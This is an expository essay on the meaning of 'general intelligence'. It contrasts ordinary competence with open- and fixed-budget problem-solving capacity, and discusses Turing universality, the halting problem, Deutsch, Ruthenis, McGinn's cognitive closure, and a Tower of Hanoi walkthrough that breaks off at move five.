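# General intelligence as the capacity to solve any problem, and how it differs from an average person's competence

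## Two meanings of "general" in general intelligence

General intelligence is the ability to solve many different kinds of problem rather than just one. Human beings are the standard example. A machine with the same ability would be an artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which several large AI companies openly aim to build. Researchers have not agreed on a definition, in large part because "general" can mean two things. It can mean that a mind does many ordinary things tolerably well, as an average adult does. It can also mean that a mind could, with enough time and help, come to solve any problem in some very wide class. People arguing about whether humans or machines are generally intelligent often switch between the two meanings.

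### The exchange between LeCun and Hassabis

"There is no such thing as general intelligence," said Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving his post as Meta's AI chief, on The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025), a podcast episode released on 15 December and quoted in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but human intelligence is highly specialised and our sense of being general is "simply an illusion". For example, humans play chess badly compared with machines, because looking ahead through the tree of possible moves takes speed and memory that a brain lacks. In an earlier talk in Paris, transcribed in the Language Log post *AMI not AGI?*, he called AGI "kind of a misnomer" for the same reason and said that Meta preferred the name Advanced Machine Intelligence.

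Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Brains, he wrote, are "in fact extremely general". He conceded that any practical, finite system has to specialise to some degree around what it is learning, but he defined generality by what a system's design could do in theory. A general system "in the Turing Machine sense" can learn anything computable "given enough time and memory (and data)". A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of step-by-step computation. Hassabis counted both the human brain and AI foundation models, the large networks that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many uses, as approximate Turing machines. He attributed the less than optimal play of Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human chess player, to finite memory and limited time for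 each decision. He was impressed that brains which evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess at all, as well as science and the 747.

Elon Musk posted "Demis is right". LeCun replied that the disagreement was largely about words. According to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Backs Demis Hassabis In Dispute With Meta's Yann LeCun*, LeCun conceded that the brain is Turing complete in theory (able to carry out any computation, given unlimited memory and time), but said it is highly inefficient at most computational problems under real constraints. He still objected to treating "general" and "human-level" as synonyms.

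### An adult who does many things, and a species that can learn "any" thing

Two months later, LeCun and three co-authors distinguished two notions of generality that they think people conflate, in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). The first is the competence of the average educated adult, who can plan, walk, use her hands, think abstractly, find her way around and make sense of what she sees. The second is the capacity of human intelligence as a whole, which people call general because it can specialise to "any" given task, such as medicine, advanced mathematics, plumbing or chess. They reject both because, they argue, each defines generality in human terms and then treats humanity as the model of it.

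Whether that charge of circularity is right depends on where the list of tasks comes from. If the list is based on what people do, people will score well on it, and we learn little from their high scores. If it has another basis, such as every computable function, the claim that people could master it may be false but isn't circular, and this is the case for Hassabis's list.

Goldfeder and colleagues also have a separate argument against each notion. Against the idea that an educated adult is general, they object that she can't play chess like a grandmaster or compose a symphony like Beethoven. But the claim was that she can do many things, and the objection is about how well she does two of them. Their argument against "any" task is stronger. People, they say, adapt superbly to the tasks that mattered in human evolution, and poorly or not at all to many others. Their main example is that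 Carlsen is worse at chess than computer programs. Another is echolocation, which some animals do and people don't do at a high level. A single task that people cannot learn, however long they try, is enough to refute "any". It is less clear whether chess is such a task, since Carlsen does play it, only worse than a machine.

The two notions also differ in subject, because "human intelligence as a whole" describes the species rather than a person. The species includes surgeons, plumbers and grandmasters, but hardly anyone is all three. A reader's comment on the LessWrong page *yann lecun on agi and ai safety* describes humans as "capable of learning anything not everything". For each trade there may be someone who could learn it, perhaps almost anyone who started early enough, but it doesn't follow that one person could learn them all.

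### Three claims and the order of their quantifiers

A *task* is a kind of work with some standard for doing it acceptably, like playing chess or filling in a tax return. A *problem* is a single question with a test for whether an answer is right, like finding mate in three from a given chess position. The *solution space* is the set of candidate answers, and it depends on how the solver sets up the problem. Someone looking for a divisor of 91 may consider every whole number from 2 to 90, or only the primes in that range, which shortens the search without changing the problem. A *budget* is the time, memory, data and outside tools that the solver may use. *Competence* is what a person or system can do now, without further learning. *Problem-solving capacity*, or *capacity* for short, is what that person or system could come to solve within a stated budget.

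Goldfeder and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between competence and capacity when they sort existing definitions of AGI. Some definitions require a system to do tasks out of the box, while others require that it can learn to do them. They separately sort the definitions by scope. The broadest scope is anything at all, the narrowest is the important things humans can do, and between them are anything important and anything humans can do.

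Now let $T$ be a list of ordinary tasks, $q(t)$ the system's present score on task $t$, and $\ell$ the level that counts as good enough. Let $C$ be a class of problems, and let $S(p,b)$ mean that the system solves problem $p$ within budget $b$. Someone who calls a system general might be claiming any of the following:

1. Ordinary competence: the system does most ordinary tasks now, at the given level. In symbols, $q(t) \ge \ell$ for most $t \in T$.
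2. Open-budget capacity: for every problem in $C$ there is some finite budget with which the system solves it. In symbols, $\forall p \in C\ \exists b\ S(p,b)$.
3. Fixed-budget capacity: one finite budget suffices for every problem in $C$. In symbols, $\exists b\ \forall p \in C\ S(p,b)$.

Open-budget and fixed-budget capacity differ only in the order of their quantifiers. With an open budget, the time and paper allowed can depend on the problem. With a fixed budget, the same amount of time and paper, set in advance, must be enough for any problem in $C$. A system with fixed-budget capacity therefore also has open-budget capacity, but the converse does not always hold.

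Suppose a clerk knows one way to find the smallest divisor greater than 1 of a whole number. She tries 2, then 3, then 4, and so on until one divides it exactly. Let $C$ contain this problem for every whole number from 2 upwards, and suppose each trial takes her a minute. For 91 she stops at 7, after six minutes. For 8,633, which is 89 × 97, she needs 88 minutes. Every number divides itself, so she never needs more than $N-1$ trials for a number $N$, and open-budget capacity therefore holds.

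If her working day is fixed at eight hours, she has time for 480 trials, which test the divisors from 2 to 481. She would fail on 237,169, which is 487 × 487, because 487 is prime and reaching it takes 486 trials, six more than she has time for. A longer day would let her solve this case, but there are infinitely many primes, so for any fixed budget some prime lies beyond the last divisor she can reach, and she will fail on its square. No single budget covers all of $C$, so she lacks fixed-budget capacity.

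(A cleverer method would not rescue her. Some numbers are so long that merely reading them takes more than a day. The same goes for any computer, so failing the fixed-budget claim over an infinite class like this one is no special mark against humans.)

If $C$ is finite and extra time and paper never hurt, a solver that can solve each problem in $C$ with some finite budget can, in principle, solve them all with the largest of those budgets. This applies to chess, which has a finite number of possible positions. But the budget needed to solve every position is far larger than anything a person has, so it is more useful to specify a budget $b^*$, such as a working day or a lifetime, than to ask whether a sufficient budget exists. The claim is then $\forall p \in C\ S(p,b^*)$, which is very strong when $b^*$ is a human lifetime and $C$ is wide.

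It is possible to have ordinary competence without open-budget capacity, or the reverse. A newborn has almost no competence, but if people have open-budget capacity for some wide class of problems, so does she, because her budget can include twenty years of growing up and going to school. A household robot with two hundred fixed routines could match an adult on a list of two hundred chores yet be unable to learn another.

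### What the two men disagreed about

In these terms Hassabis asserted open-budget capacity, with $C$ as everything computable. His "enough time and memory (and data)" is the $\exists b$. LeCun's point was about how little of that class people can handle on the budget that people actually have. Both can be right. The clerk finds the smallest divisor of any number you like if she may take as long as she needs, and there are still infinitely many numbers that she cannot finish in an eight-hour day. (Her shortfall is milder than the one LeCun has in mind, since most numbers have a very small divisor and take her only a minute or two.)

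So LeCun had a case for calling the dispute semantic, but it isn't wholly so, because humans might lack open-budget capacity. LeCun's position on this seems to have shifted. According to Benzinga, he granted in December that the brain is Turing complete in theory. In February Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, called even approximate Turing-completeness "far from an obvious fact". They deny that humans have universal intelligence, which they define as acting intelligently across all computable environments, or general intelligence in Hassabis's sense. But they argue for this mostly from the limits of human memory, time and attention, which count against capacity on a fixed human budget and barely affect the open-budget claim. They also argue that people can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of possible functions. That might be a stronger objection, depending on how one counts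 the functions and why the rest should matter.

The invention of chess is some evidence of wide capacity, because it shows people setting themselves problems that no ancestor faced. But it is poor evidence about *every* computable problem, since people can only invent what they are able to think of. Goldfeder and colleagues make a related point, that we feel general because we cannot perceive our blind spots. Inventing a game also doesn't show that people can play it well.

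Hassabis's and LeCun's uses of "general" each have an awkward consequence. Hassabis described both people and today's foundation models as approximate Turing machines, so if that is enough to be general, the models already have the same sort of generality he credits to people. Yet in the same month, his DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg predicted that "minimal AGI" could arrive as early as 2028. The Decoder reports that he meant agents that can handle many human cognitive tasks, which is closer to ordinary competence. If, as in LeCun's usage, a general mind must do well across all possible tasks with realistic resources, nothing is or ever will be general, and the word no longer distinguishes an adult from a chess program.

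LeCun would accept that and drop the word "general". He, Goldfeder and their colleagues propose a different target for AI research, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. They argue that the wording matters because researchers who believe humans are general will aim to imitate humans, a goal they consider far too limited.

### Broad, shallow and narrow

The same adult can be broad, shallow or narrow, depending on what someone compares her with. Breadth is how many kinds of task she does at all. Depth is how difficult a task of one kind can get before her performance fails. Suppose she does 90 out of a list of 100 everyday tasks passably, among them cooking, driving, reading a lease, calming a child and playing a legal game of chess. A chess program does one. Suppose further that she does only two of the hundred at a professional level, and that somebody then adds 9,900 tasks that neither she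 nor the program can do, such as catching moths by echolocation. (The numbers are invented.)

| Comparison | The adult | The chess program |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday tasks, passable level | 90 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| Everyday tasks, professional level | 2 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| Everyday tasks plus 9,900 others, passable level | 90 of 10,000 | 1 of 10,000 |

She is broad compared with the program. She is shallow compared with professionals, because the level $\ell$ is higher, and narrow when measured against the long list, because $T$ is larger and she can do under one per cent of it. Her abilities are the same in every row, and she does ninety times as many tasks as the program in both the top and bottom rows. Reversing their order would require adding tasks that the program can do and she can't. LeCun's observation that people can do only a tiny fraction of all possible tasks is therefore compatible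 with people having the broadest minds known so far.

These fractions are meaningless until someone decides which tasks go on the list and how to divide them, since cooking could count as one task or fifty. The everyday list overstates the adult's generality because people wrote it, so the complaint about circularity is partly right. The list of all possible tasks understates it, because nearly all of those tasks are of no use to anyone. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves exclude useless tasks from the target they propose, but they leave others to decide which tasks are useful.

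## From running any program to understanding anything

Hassabis called brains general "in the Turing Machine sense". The phrase refers to an imaginary machine for carrying out step-by-step procedures, which the British mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936. Very simple devices can carry out every such procedure, and so can a person with a pencil and enough paper. David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a pioneer of quantum computing, and Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI safety, both start from this result and argue for a much stronger claim, that nothing in the world is beyond human understanding.

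### What a universal machine does

A Turing machine has a tape divided into squares, a head that looks at one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. The tape is as long as the job requires. The machine is always in one of a finite number of states, which keep its place in the procedure. What goes in is a row of symbols on the tape. At each step the head reads the symbol in front of it, and the machine looks up the rule for that symbol and its present state. The rule fixes which symbol to write there, whether to move left or right, and which state to enter next. When a rule tells the machine to stop, what comes out is whatever is then on the tape. (For some inputs it never stops.)

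Here is the rule table of a machine that adds one to a binary number. The machine starts at the rightmost digit and has a single working state.

| Symbol read | Symbol written | Next move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | go one square left and carry on |
| 0 | 1 | stop |
| blank | 1 | stop |

Given 1011, which is eleven, the machine turns the last two 1s into 0s, turns the next 0 into a 1 and stops. The tape now reads 1100, which is twelve. The rule for blanks covers numbers like 111, where the answer needs an extra digit.

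That machine can only add one. A *universal* Turing machine also has a fixed table, but its input contains both the rule table of some other machine, written out as symbols, and the input meant for that other machine. The universal machine records the other machine's state and position on its tape. It finds the rule that applies, makes the change, updates the record and repeats. Its output is exactly what the other machine would have produced. So one fixed machine can do the work of any other Turing machine, given its rule table. Turing meant his machines to cover anything a person could work out by following definite rules on paper, and nobody has since found a step-by-step method that they can't carry out. The Church–Turing thesis says that they can carry out every such method. Few people doubt it, though it is not a theorem, because "step-by-step method" is an informal idea.

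Either a machine is universal, meaning it can imitate every Turing machine, or there is some computation it can't do. For example, a device with a hundred states and nothing to write on can't always tell whether a row of opening brackets is as long as the row of closing brackets that follows it. There are 101 possible counts from 0 to 100 opening brackets, so at least two of them must leave the device in the same state. It then treats those two counts alike, and will be wrong about at least one of them. A device with more states fails in the same way on longer rows, but one with an unlimited tape to write on can compare rows of any length.

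A system needs little more than that to be universal. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on how many neighbours are alive, is universal if the grid is unlimited. The chip in a washing machine is also universal, up to the limit of its memory. Deutsch told the podcaster Joseph Walker, in *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, that manufacturers used to build special circuits for washing machines and then found it cheaper to program a general-purpose chip.

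A person qualifies too, because she can read a symbol, look up a rule, write a symbol and move along one square, so with unlimited paper and patience she can work through any rule table. She needs the unlimited paper because a brain by itself has finite memory, which makes it, like a laptop, similar to the bracket device with an enormous number of states. Deutsch told Walker that his own computer was only "a very good approximation" to a universal machine, since it has finite memory and will eventually break down. A person also makes slips, and over a long calculation uncorrected slips would ruin the result. According to *Book Review*, a long summary of Deutsch's *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), this is why he thinks universality requires a digital system, meaning one that returns to a standard set of symbols despite small variations. For example, a badly written 7 is still read as a 7,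 so the next step can start from a clean copy.

### Questions with no general solver

There are well-posed questions that no universal machine can answer in general. The best-known example is the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever.

Suppose some program $H$ always got this right. Then someone could write a program $D$ that takes the text of a program $p$ and uses $H$ to find out whether $p$ would stop when given its own text as input. If $H$'s answer is that $p$ would stop, $D$ goes into an endless loop. If $H$'s answer is that $p$ would run forever, $D$ stops. So when $D$ is given its own text, it loops forever if $H$'s answer is that $D$ will stop, and it stops if $H$'s answer is that $D$ will loop forever. $H$ is wrong about $D$ either way, so no such $H$ can exist.

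Each halting question still has an answer. Take a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. It will stop only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, which mathematicians have been trying to settle since 1742 and could still succeed in settling. The theorem rules out a single method that answers every such question correctly. The order of the quantifiers matters here, as it did for the clerk and her divisors. For each question, either "print yes" or "print no" is a program that gives the right answer, but no one program works for all the questions. If $C$ is the class of all halting questions, then no machine has open-budget capacity for $C$. Running a program for long enough will show that it stops, if it does, but waiting can't show that it never will.

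If a computer could in principle simulate a person, the same theorem applies to people, but it limits them less than it seems to. Deutsch pointed out to Walker that an algorithm, strictly defined, has to finish and compute what was intended, whereas thinking need not do either. Someone who works on an unsolved physics problem for a year may end up with a solution, nothing, or the view that the problem is insoluble. A mathematician can work this way on one halting question after another, settling some and abandoning others, without being the perfect solver that the theorem rules out.

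According to *Book Review*, Deutsch also defends his doctrine that problems are soluble against the challenge of undecidability. He argues that for any given undecidable problem, we can imagine a procedure that would solve it if physics allowed, such as assigning a person to every natural number and having them all move infinitely fast. He concludes that facts about undecidability are facts about physics. This fits his principle that any transformation of the physical world is either forbidden by the laws of nature or achievable with the right knowledge. But it fits only because a general solution to the halting problem counts as forbidden, which leaves a class of clear questions that no one will ever be able to answer in full.

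The other limit is that a universal machine can run any program but doesn't come with the programs. In the dialogue with Walker, Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, granted that there is some universal machine that could converse in any language, solve physics problems, drive a car and change a baby, but he doubted that this was much help to anyone trying to build one. Deutsch agreed and said the machine would mainly lack knowledge. It "can be programmed to" do these things, but somebody has to create the knowledge to write the program. Pinker added that much of that knowledge has to come from experiments, such as clinical trials, whose speed is limited by how fast things happen in the world.

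A machine that can run a solution can't necessarily find it. In principle, if answers to a problem are easy to check, a universal machine can find a correct one, if one exists, by trying every possible string of symbols in order, though this would usually take an absurdly long time. The method doesn't work without a mechanical check. For example, a machine that printed every possible physics textbook would eventually print the correct one, but would have no way to identify it.

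### Deutsch's universal explainers

In *The Beginning of Infinity* Deutsch claims that people are universal explainers: they can create and understand any explanation that it is possible to understand. A good explanation, in his sense, accounts for what we observe and is hard to vary, so that changing its details would spoil it. The class of things over which he claims universality is therefore much wider than the computable functions. As numbered premises, his argument runs roughly like this:

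1. Given enough time and memory, a universal computer can emulate anything that physical objects do, as accurately as we like.
2. People are universal in this sense, so other minds can surpass them only in speed and memory.
3. People can make up for a lack of speed or memory with computers, as they did for centuries with pencil and paper.
4. If something were beyond human understanding for any other reason, the world would not be explicable, and believing in such a thing amounts to an appeal to the supernatural.
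5. Creating explanations is one general ability, which a being has completely or not at all, and people have it.
6. Therefore people can understand anything that it is possible to understand.

Deutsch states the premise about emulation in an essay on the Oxford Martin School's website and calls it a deep property of the laws of physics. In *The Deutsch Files II*, a 2024 interview with Naval, he considers aliens from Alpha Centauri with better computers than ours. These could be faster and have more memory, he says, "but that's it." He acknowledges that this would not hold if quantum theory were wrong.

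Even if we grant all that, the first three premises show only that a person could emulate the aliens by running their programs slowly. Whether she could understand those programs depends on the claims about explicability and about explaining being all-or-nothing, and both are open to doubt.

The appeal to the supernatural is Deutsch's reply to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who wrote that parts of reality might be beyond our brains just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch thinks this amounts to bringing back the gods. But quantum theory isn't supernatural just because chimpanzees can't follow it, and Deutsch's premise confuses "inexplicable to us" with "inexplicable". Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* goes further and calls Rees's view the more scientific one, since natural selection shaped us to reproduce, not to understand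 black holes or protein folding. That shows only that evolution doesn't guarantee we can understand them. An ability can extend far beyond the purpose that produced it. For example, the washing machine's chip could play chess if someone gave it the program and a bit more memory.

Deutsch supports the claim that explaining is all-or-nothing with some evidence and an analogy to systems for writing numbers. As *Book Review* tells it, the ancient Greek system could not write numbers above a certain size, while the numerals we use now can write any whole number with a few digits and a rule about position. Deutsch calls this a jump to universality, and it illustrates well how a small change in the rules can remove a limit completely. But we know that the numerals cover every whole number because we can say exactly what the whole numbers are. Nobody has a similar description of all possible explanations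 that we could use to check whether people can reach them all.

For evidence, Deutsch cites the psychologist Richard Byrne, who found that apes can copy complicated behaviour by breaking it into parts, without knowing why each part is there. If so, animals may have no explanations at all, and a chimpanzee's failure with trigonometry would be different in kind from any failure humans might face. *Book Review* presents this as suggestive, not settled. Even if it is right about apes, it doesn't follow that anyone who can create some explanations can create all of them. It is easy to imagine an explainer that is good at some kinds of explanation and hopeless at others. Deutsch allows in the book that there might be levels between creating no explanations and being able to create all of them, and only tentatively assumes that there are none.

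### Ruthenis's argument from modelling

Ruthenis makes his case in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*. His main subject there is the danger from advanced AI, but the argument about human intelligence stands on its own:

1. A Turing-complete system can model any computable mathematical system.
2. Human modelling is Turing-complete: we can imagine and model any mathematical object.
3. Everything in the world can be described as a mathematical object, because complex things are built out of simpler ones.
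4. Therefore people can comprehend any system and solve problems in any environment, except where working memory or processing power runs out, and those are limits of quantity.

Working memory holds only a handful of things at once, but Ruthenis argues that we get around this limit by chunking, or treating many parts as a single thing. For example, we treat a series of chess moves as a strategy and a mass of traders as a market. These chunks follow their own rules, which we also learn. The rules of narrative, for instance, have little to do with those of grammar. When chunking isn't enough, it may be enough to work things out with pen and paper.

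He also thinks any capable mind would have to be like this. A mind is smaller than the world it lives in, so it has to work with summaries. It can't know in advance what the objects at the next level of description will be like, whether that level is chemistry or geopolitics, so it must be able to model anything. This seems too strong, because a crow's mind is also smaller than the world, and crows get by very well with summaries of the parts they encounter.

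In the comments below the post, Ruthenis offered some evidence that general intelligence exists. If every species had only its own collection of special-purpose abilities, he would expect some animals to baffle us. We would see octopuses carry out sequences of actions that led to good results for the octopus, and we would be unable, even in principle, to understand why. But he says we can always work out why an animal does what it does. In that case he would also expect the universe to be full of processes that were impossible to understand, not just difficult, and we don't seem to find any.

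This has some merit, since it is at least a prediction that could have failed. But explaining after the fact why an octopus opened a jar is a fairly loose test of whether we can model its cognition, and our success with octopuses is little evidence about minds more capable than ours. Another reader objected that people may be smarter than octopuses without having reached the upper limit of intelligence. Ruthenis answered that without general intelligence there would be no such thing as "smarter", only different specialisations, and it would be odd that we lack none of the animals' mental machinery. The reader replied that many other species can also be usefully ranked against each other. Either those species are also generally intelligent, or it is possible to be smarter without being general.

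### A threshold or a matter of degree

Ruthenis believes that a system either has general intelligence or doesn't, and his model for this is Turing-completeness. When readers pressed him, he said that general intelligence is something more, a planning method that can immediately use any model the mind constructs. If you had completely forgotten noughts and crosses, and somebody told you the rules and gave you an hour to think before playing against an opponent who moves at random, you would probably win. He argues that you would do it mostly by looking over the rules and noticing things, such as the value of the centre square, before playing any practice games. A person can plan with a concept as soon as they have learned it from a description, whereas an animal learns that a new fruit is good by eating it.

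One reader accepted that there is an architectural threshold but thought that we passed it long ago. It separates devices with a fixed number of states and no writable memory from those that combine memory with rules for using it. Ordinary computers are past the threshold, and many animals probably are too. After that, progress comes from more memory, better algorithms and above all accumulated content (concepts, skills and rules of thumb). Programmers have been combining universal computers with planning methods for decades without seeing any sudden leap. On this view, people outdid other animals because language and culture let them accumulate content over generations. Ruthenis replied that language is useful only to a mind that can already plan with concepts it has never tried out. If no special ability were needed, he said, we should see rudimentary cultures like those of early humans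 in many more species.

Another reader agreed that universality is binary but denied that anything dramatic happens at the boundary. In this reader's view, qualities such as the complexity of what a system has learned may rise smoothly, and at some point the system becomes universal. Ruthenis expects a change there because a mind that can build new abstractions out of its old ones no longer has to wait for feedback from the world. The reader replied that many feedback loops already exist, such as better AI helping researchers make better AI, and saw no reason to expect a new one to be much stronger.

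The mathematics seems to support the second reader. Either way, it supports Ruthenis's claim of a threshold but not the claim of a leap.

Whether a system is universal tells us little about what it can do with a realistic amount of time and memory. A programming language in which the length of every loop must be fixed before the loop starts is not universal, but it can do arithmetic, test whether numbers are prime and find the best move in chess by exhaustive search. A universal machine with room for only a few dozen symbols can do far less.

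Ruthenis partly concedes this. He says a system may have to grow into its generality, as humans did over thousands of years of hunting and gathering with modern-sized brains. He also holds that nobody can reliably tell a weak general intelligence from a very good non-general one by its behaviour. One reader suggested removing everything about some science from an AI's training data and seeing whether the AI can reinvent that science from the problems that gave rise to it. Ruthenis was sceptical of such tests, because a small discovery might come from combining known ideas and most people couldn't make a large one. But if we can't detect the threshold from behaviour, it is hard to see how we could show that nearly all humans are past it. Ruthenis relies mainly on introspection, the theoretical argument, and our not having met anything we can't model.

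### The schoolchild and the proof

A patient ten-year-old could check a proof if it were written out so fully that every line followed from earlier lines by one of a dozen rules for rearranging symbols. She would compare each line with the rules, and after some months she could correctly say that the proof is valid, even if she had no idea what the theorem was about.

The child shows that "model" has two meanings in Ruthenis's argument. If modelling a system means working through its steps, then people with paper can model anything computable, but it doesn't follow that they comprehend it. If modelling means comprehending, then the premise that people can model any mathematical object is what he set out to prove.

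His best answer is chunking. The child could learn to see fifty lines as one lemma, and several lemmas as a strategy, until the whole proof made sense to her. People often learn mathematics this way. But it works only if the proof has a structure she can compress. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check well over a thousand separate cases. Mathematicians understand the strategy and trust the result, but nobody has all the cases in their head. If the shortest explanation of some truth consists entirely of such cases, storing it on paper won't make anyone understand it.

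This objection has less force against Deutsch, since he doesn't equate running a program with explaining something. He can say that the child lacks knowledge but could acquire it, which is probably true of this child and most proofs. But to extend that claim to every possible explanation, he needs his premise that explaining is all-or-nothing, and the universality of computation doesn't support that premise.

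A learner needs a language in which to frame its hypotheses. Any universal programming language can express every computable hypothesis, but a learner that considers every program will be too slow to be practical. Fast learners have a narrower language or a strong prior, which is an assumption about which hypotheses are likely. Nobody knows whether there is a language that a learner can use efficiently and into which every other efficiently learnable language can be efficiently translated.

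If there is, a mind that used it could learn in reasonable time whatever any other mind could. If there isn't, two minds might both be Turing-complete, and each might pick up in an afternoon things that the other would not learn before the stars went out. Calling that difference merely quantitative would be correct and not very informative. Deutsch himself once set a stricter standard. In an earlier book, *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), he discussed universal virtual-reality generators and reserved the word "universality" for machines that don't need impracticably large resources. By that standard a person with a pencil falls short even in computation, since the best known methods for simulating a quantum computer by hand take exponentially many steps. (She could build a quantum computer, of course, and Deutsch would let her count it.)

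### Cognitive closure

Some philosophers think that human understanding has limits, and that we can already identify one of them. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), Colin McGinn calls a mind cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts can't lead it to grasp that property. A monkey's mind, for example, is presumably closed to the property of being an electron. "Representational power is not all or nothing," he writes, whereas Deutsch and Ruthenis hold that it is. In McGinn's view, minds are biological products that, like bodies, suit some tasks better than others.

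He credits the general idea to Noam Chomsky and Jerry Fodor. Chomsky, a linguist, distinguished problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which they are not. Fodor, a philosopher of psychology, used the phrase "epistemic boundedness" for much the same idea. Our inability to understand something doesn't make it unreal or magical, just as our inability to see ultraviolet light doesn't make it unreal.

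McGinn's example of a human limit is the link between brain and consciousness. He is sure that some natural property of the brain explains why we are conscious, but he thinks we can't form the concept of it. Introspection shows us our experiences but not how they depend on the brain. He also argues that a full theory of that dependence would explain how a bat's brain produces the experience of echolocation, and that to understand the theory we would have to know what that experience is like. But people can't form concepts of kinds of experience they have never had, so we have reason to doubt that we could grasp the theory.

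All of this is compatible with Turing universality. Someone could simulate a bat's brain on paper, neuron by neuron, and still lack the concept that explains why the bat experiences anything, just as the child can check the proof without understanding its concepts. So Deutsch and Ruthenis can't refute McGinn by pointing out that people can compute anything computable.

A better reply is that McGinn asks too much of understanding. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, separate two things that the word covers. One is having a true theory of something. The other is having an intuitive grasp of that theory, so that it makes sense to us. People can have either without the other:

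| Can people reach the true theory? | Do they have an intuitive grasp? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The Earth moves round the Sun |
| Yes | No | Quantum superposition, perhaps |
| No | Of a false theory instead | Dualism about the mind, as McGinn sees it |
| No | No | The link between brain and consciousness, as McGinn sees it |

Vlerick and Boudry argue that McGinn sets out to show that the true theory is out of reach, but offers evidence only that we would find it baffling. Physicists use the equations of quantum mechanics with great success, although a particle in two places at once may never make intuitive sense to anyone. Vlerick and Boudry also cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who replies that anyone trying to fix the outer limits of our powers should at least look at the concepts that the relevant sciences have made available, which McGinn hardly does. Dennett adds that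 thought experiments he calls intuition pumps can stretch our intuitions; people once found a moving Earth as absurd as they now find quantum mechanics.

The charge fits McGinn's passages about our deep bafflement, which he himself treats as only suggestive. It fits his bat argument less well, because that argument is about which concepts we can form. Another critic, Arias Domínguez (2019), in *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta*, thinks the closure thesis expresses an intuition and isn't properly an argument, so it has no premises to refute. Vlerick and Boudry add that they haven't shown the human mind to be open to everything; at most, they have shown that McGinn didn't prove otherwise.

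Their defence also supports less than Deutsch claims. He rejects the idea that science is only prediction, so a theory that works but makes sense to nobody would do little to show that humans are universal explainers. Scientific American uses the same example, quantum mechanics, to argue that physics is already running into cognitive limits. Deutsch says the theory makes perfect sense to him, on the interpretation in which every possible outcome happens in some universe. Whether quantum mechanics counts for or against human universality depends on whether understanding a theory requires an intuitive grasp of it.

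### Noticing a limit from inside

If people were closed to something, they might in some cases be able to tell. McGinn imagines a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it perceives. It could never think of atoms, so it could never explain why ice melts, but it would see ice melt and wonder why. A puzzle that lasts for centuries might therefore be a sign of closure, though a poor one, because difficult problems that we can solve also last for centuries. Locke thought the nature of solid matter was forever beyond us, and he seems to have been wrong.

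Other limits would leave no visible puzzle. Suppose a program receives the digits of π one at a time and tries to predict each digit from the five before it. As far as anyone can tell, it will do no better than chance, and its best model will be that the digits are random. It can't represent the circle, so nothing appears to be missing. In the same way, a regularity that people couldn't represent might look like noise to us. Ruthenis's observation that we have never met anything we can't model is therefore some evidence against limits that leave a visible puzzle, but hardly any against limits like the program's.

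Deutsch gave Walker an example that illustrates the difficulty, though he used it to argue that a creative machine must be free to think of anything. In 1900 nobody could have guessed that the properties of uranium would matter to the supply of electricity in 2000. A machine built in 1900 that was unable to think of uranium would have tried steam, chemistry and sunlight, and eventually run out of ideas. It could have noticed that it was stuck, but not that its inability to think of uranium was the reason.

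If the Church–Turing thesis is right, the halting theorem applies to human methods as much as to machines, so people have discovered one of their own limits by their own reasoning. They could prove it because they could state the question. Evidence of a concept that we can't form would probably have to come from another mind that reliably predicted events we had attributed to chance but couldn't teach us how to predict them. Even then, we might not know whether we lacked the concept or only needed more time.

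## Modelling a question and searching for its answer

To solve any question in some class, a mind has to model the question, by describing it in a form it can work on, and then find an answer that fits the description. In the late 1950s Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of AI, tried to write a single computer program that could find the answer to any question once people had described it. Much of the difficulty turned out to be in describing the questions.

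### The Tower of Hanoi as a problem space

For Newell and Simon, a problem consists of an initial state, a set of operators and a test for recognising the goal. A state is one way things could be. An operator changes one state into another. Anderson (1993) explains that a full description of an operator includes both what must be true before it applies and what it changes. The *problem space* consists of all the possible states and the operators. A solution is a sequence of operators that leads from the initial state to one that passes the test.

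In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, three discs of different sizes start on peg A with the largest at the bottom, and the aim is to move them all to peg C. Discs move one at a time, only from the top of a peg, and never onto a smaller disc. Each disc can be on any of the three pegs, and the rules fix the order of discs that share a peg, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 states. The solution space is the set of possible move sequences. No state allows more than three legal moves, so there are at most $3^7 = 2{,}187$ legal sequences of seven moves. Exactly one of these solves the puzzle, and no shorter sequence does.

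Someone could find a solution by trying sequences of operators until one worked. The General Problem Solver (GPS), which Newell and Simon began in 1957 with the programmer Cliff Shaw, instead used means-ends analysis, as Laird and Rosenbloom (1992) describe in *In Pursuit of Mind*. GPS computed the differences between the current state and the goal, then chose the operator that would best reduce the most important difference. If something prevented that operator from applying, GPS treated the obstacle as a new problem and repeated the same steps.

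In the puzzle, the most important difference is that the large disc is on A and should be on C. It can't move while the others are on top of it, so the medium disc has to go to B. But the small disc is on top of the medium one, so it has to go somewhere other than B, which leaves C. That is the first move GPS can actually make, and the others follow in the same way:

| Move | Disc | From | To | Purpose |
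|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | small | A | C | free the medium disc |
| 2 | medium | A | B | free the large disc |
| 3 | small | C | B | clear peg C |
| 4 | large | A | C | put the large disc in place |
| 5 | small | B | A | free the medium disc |
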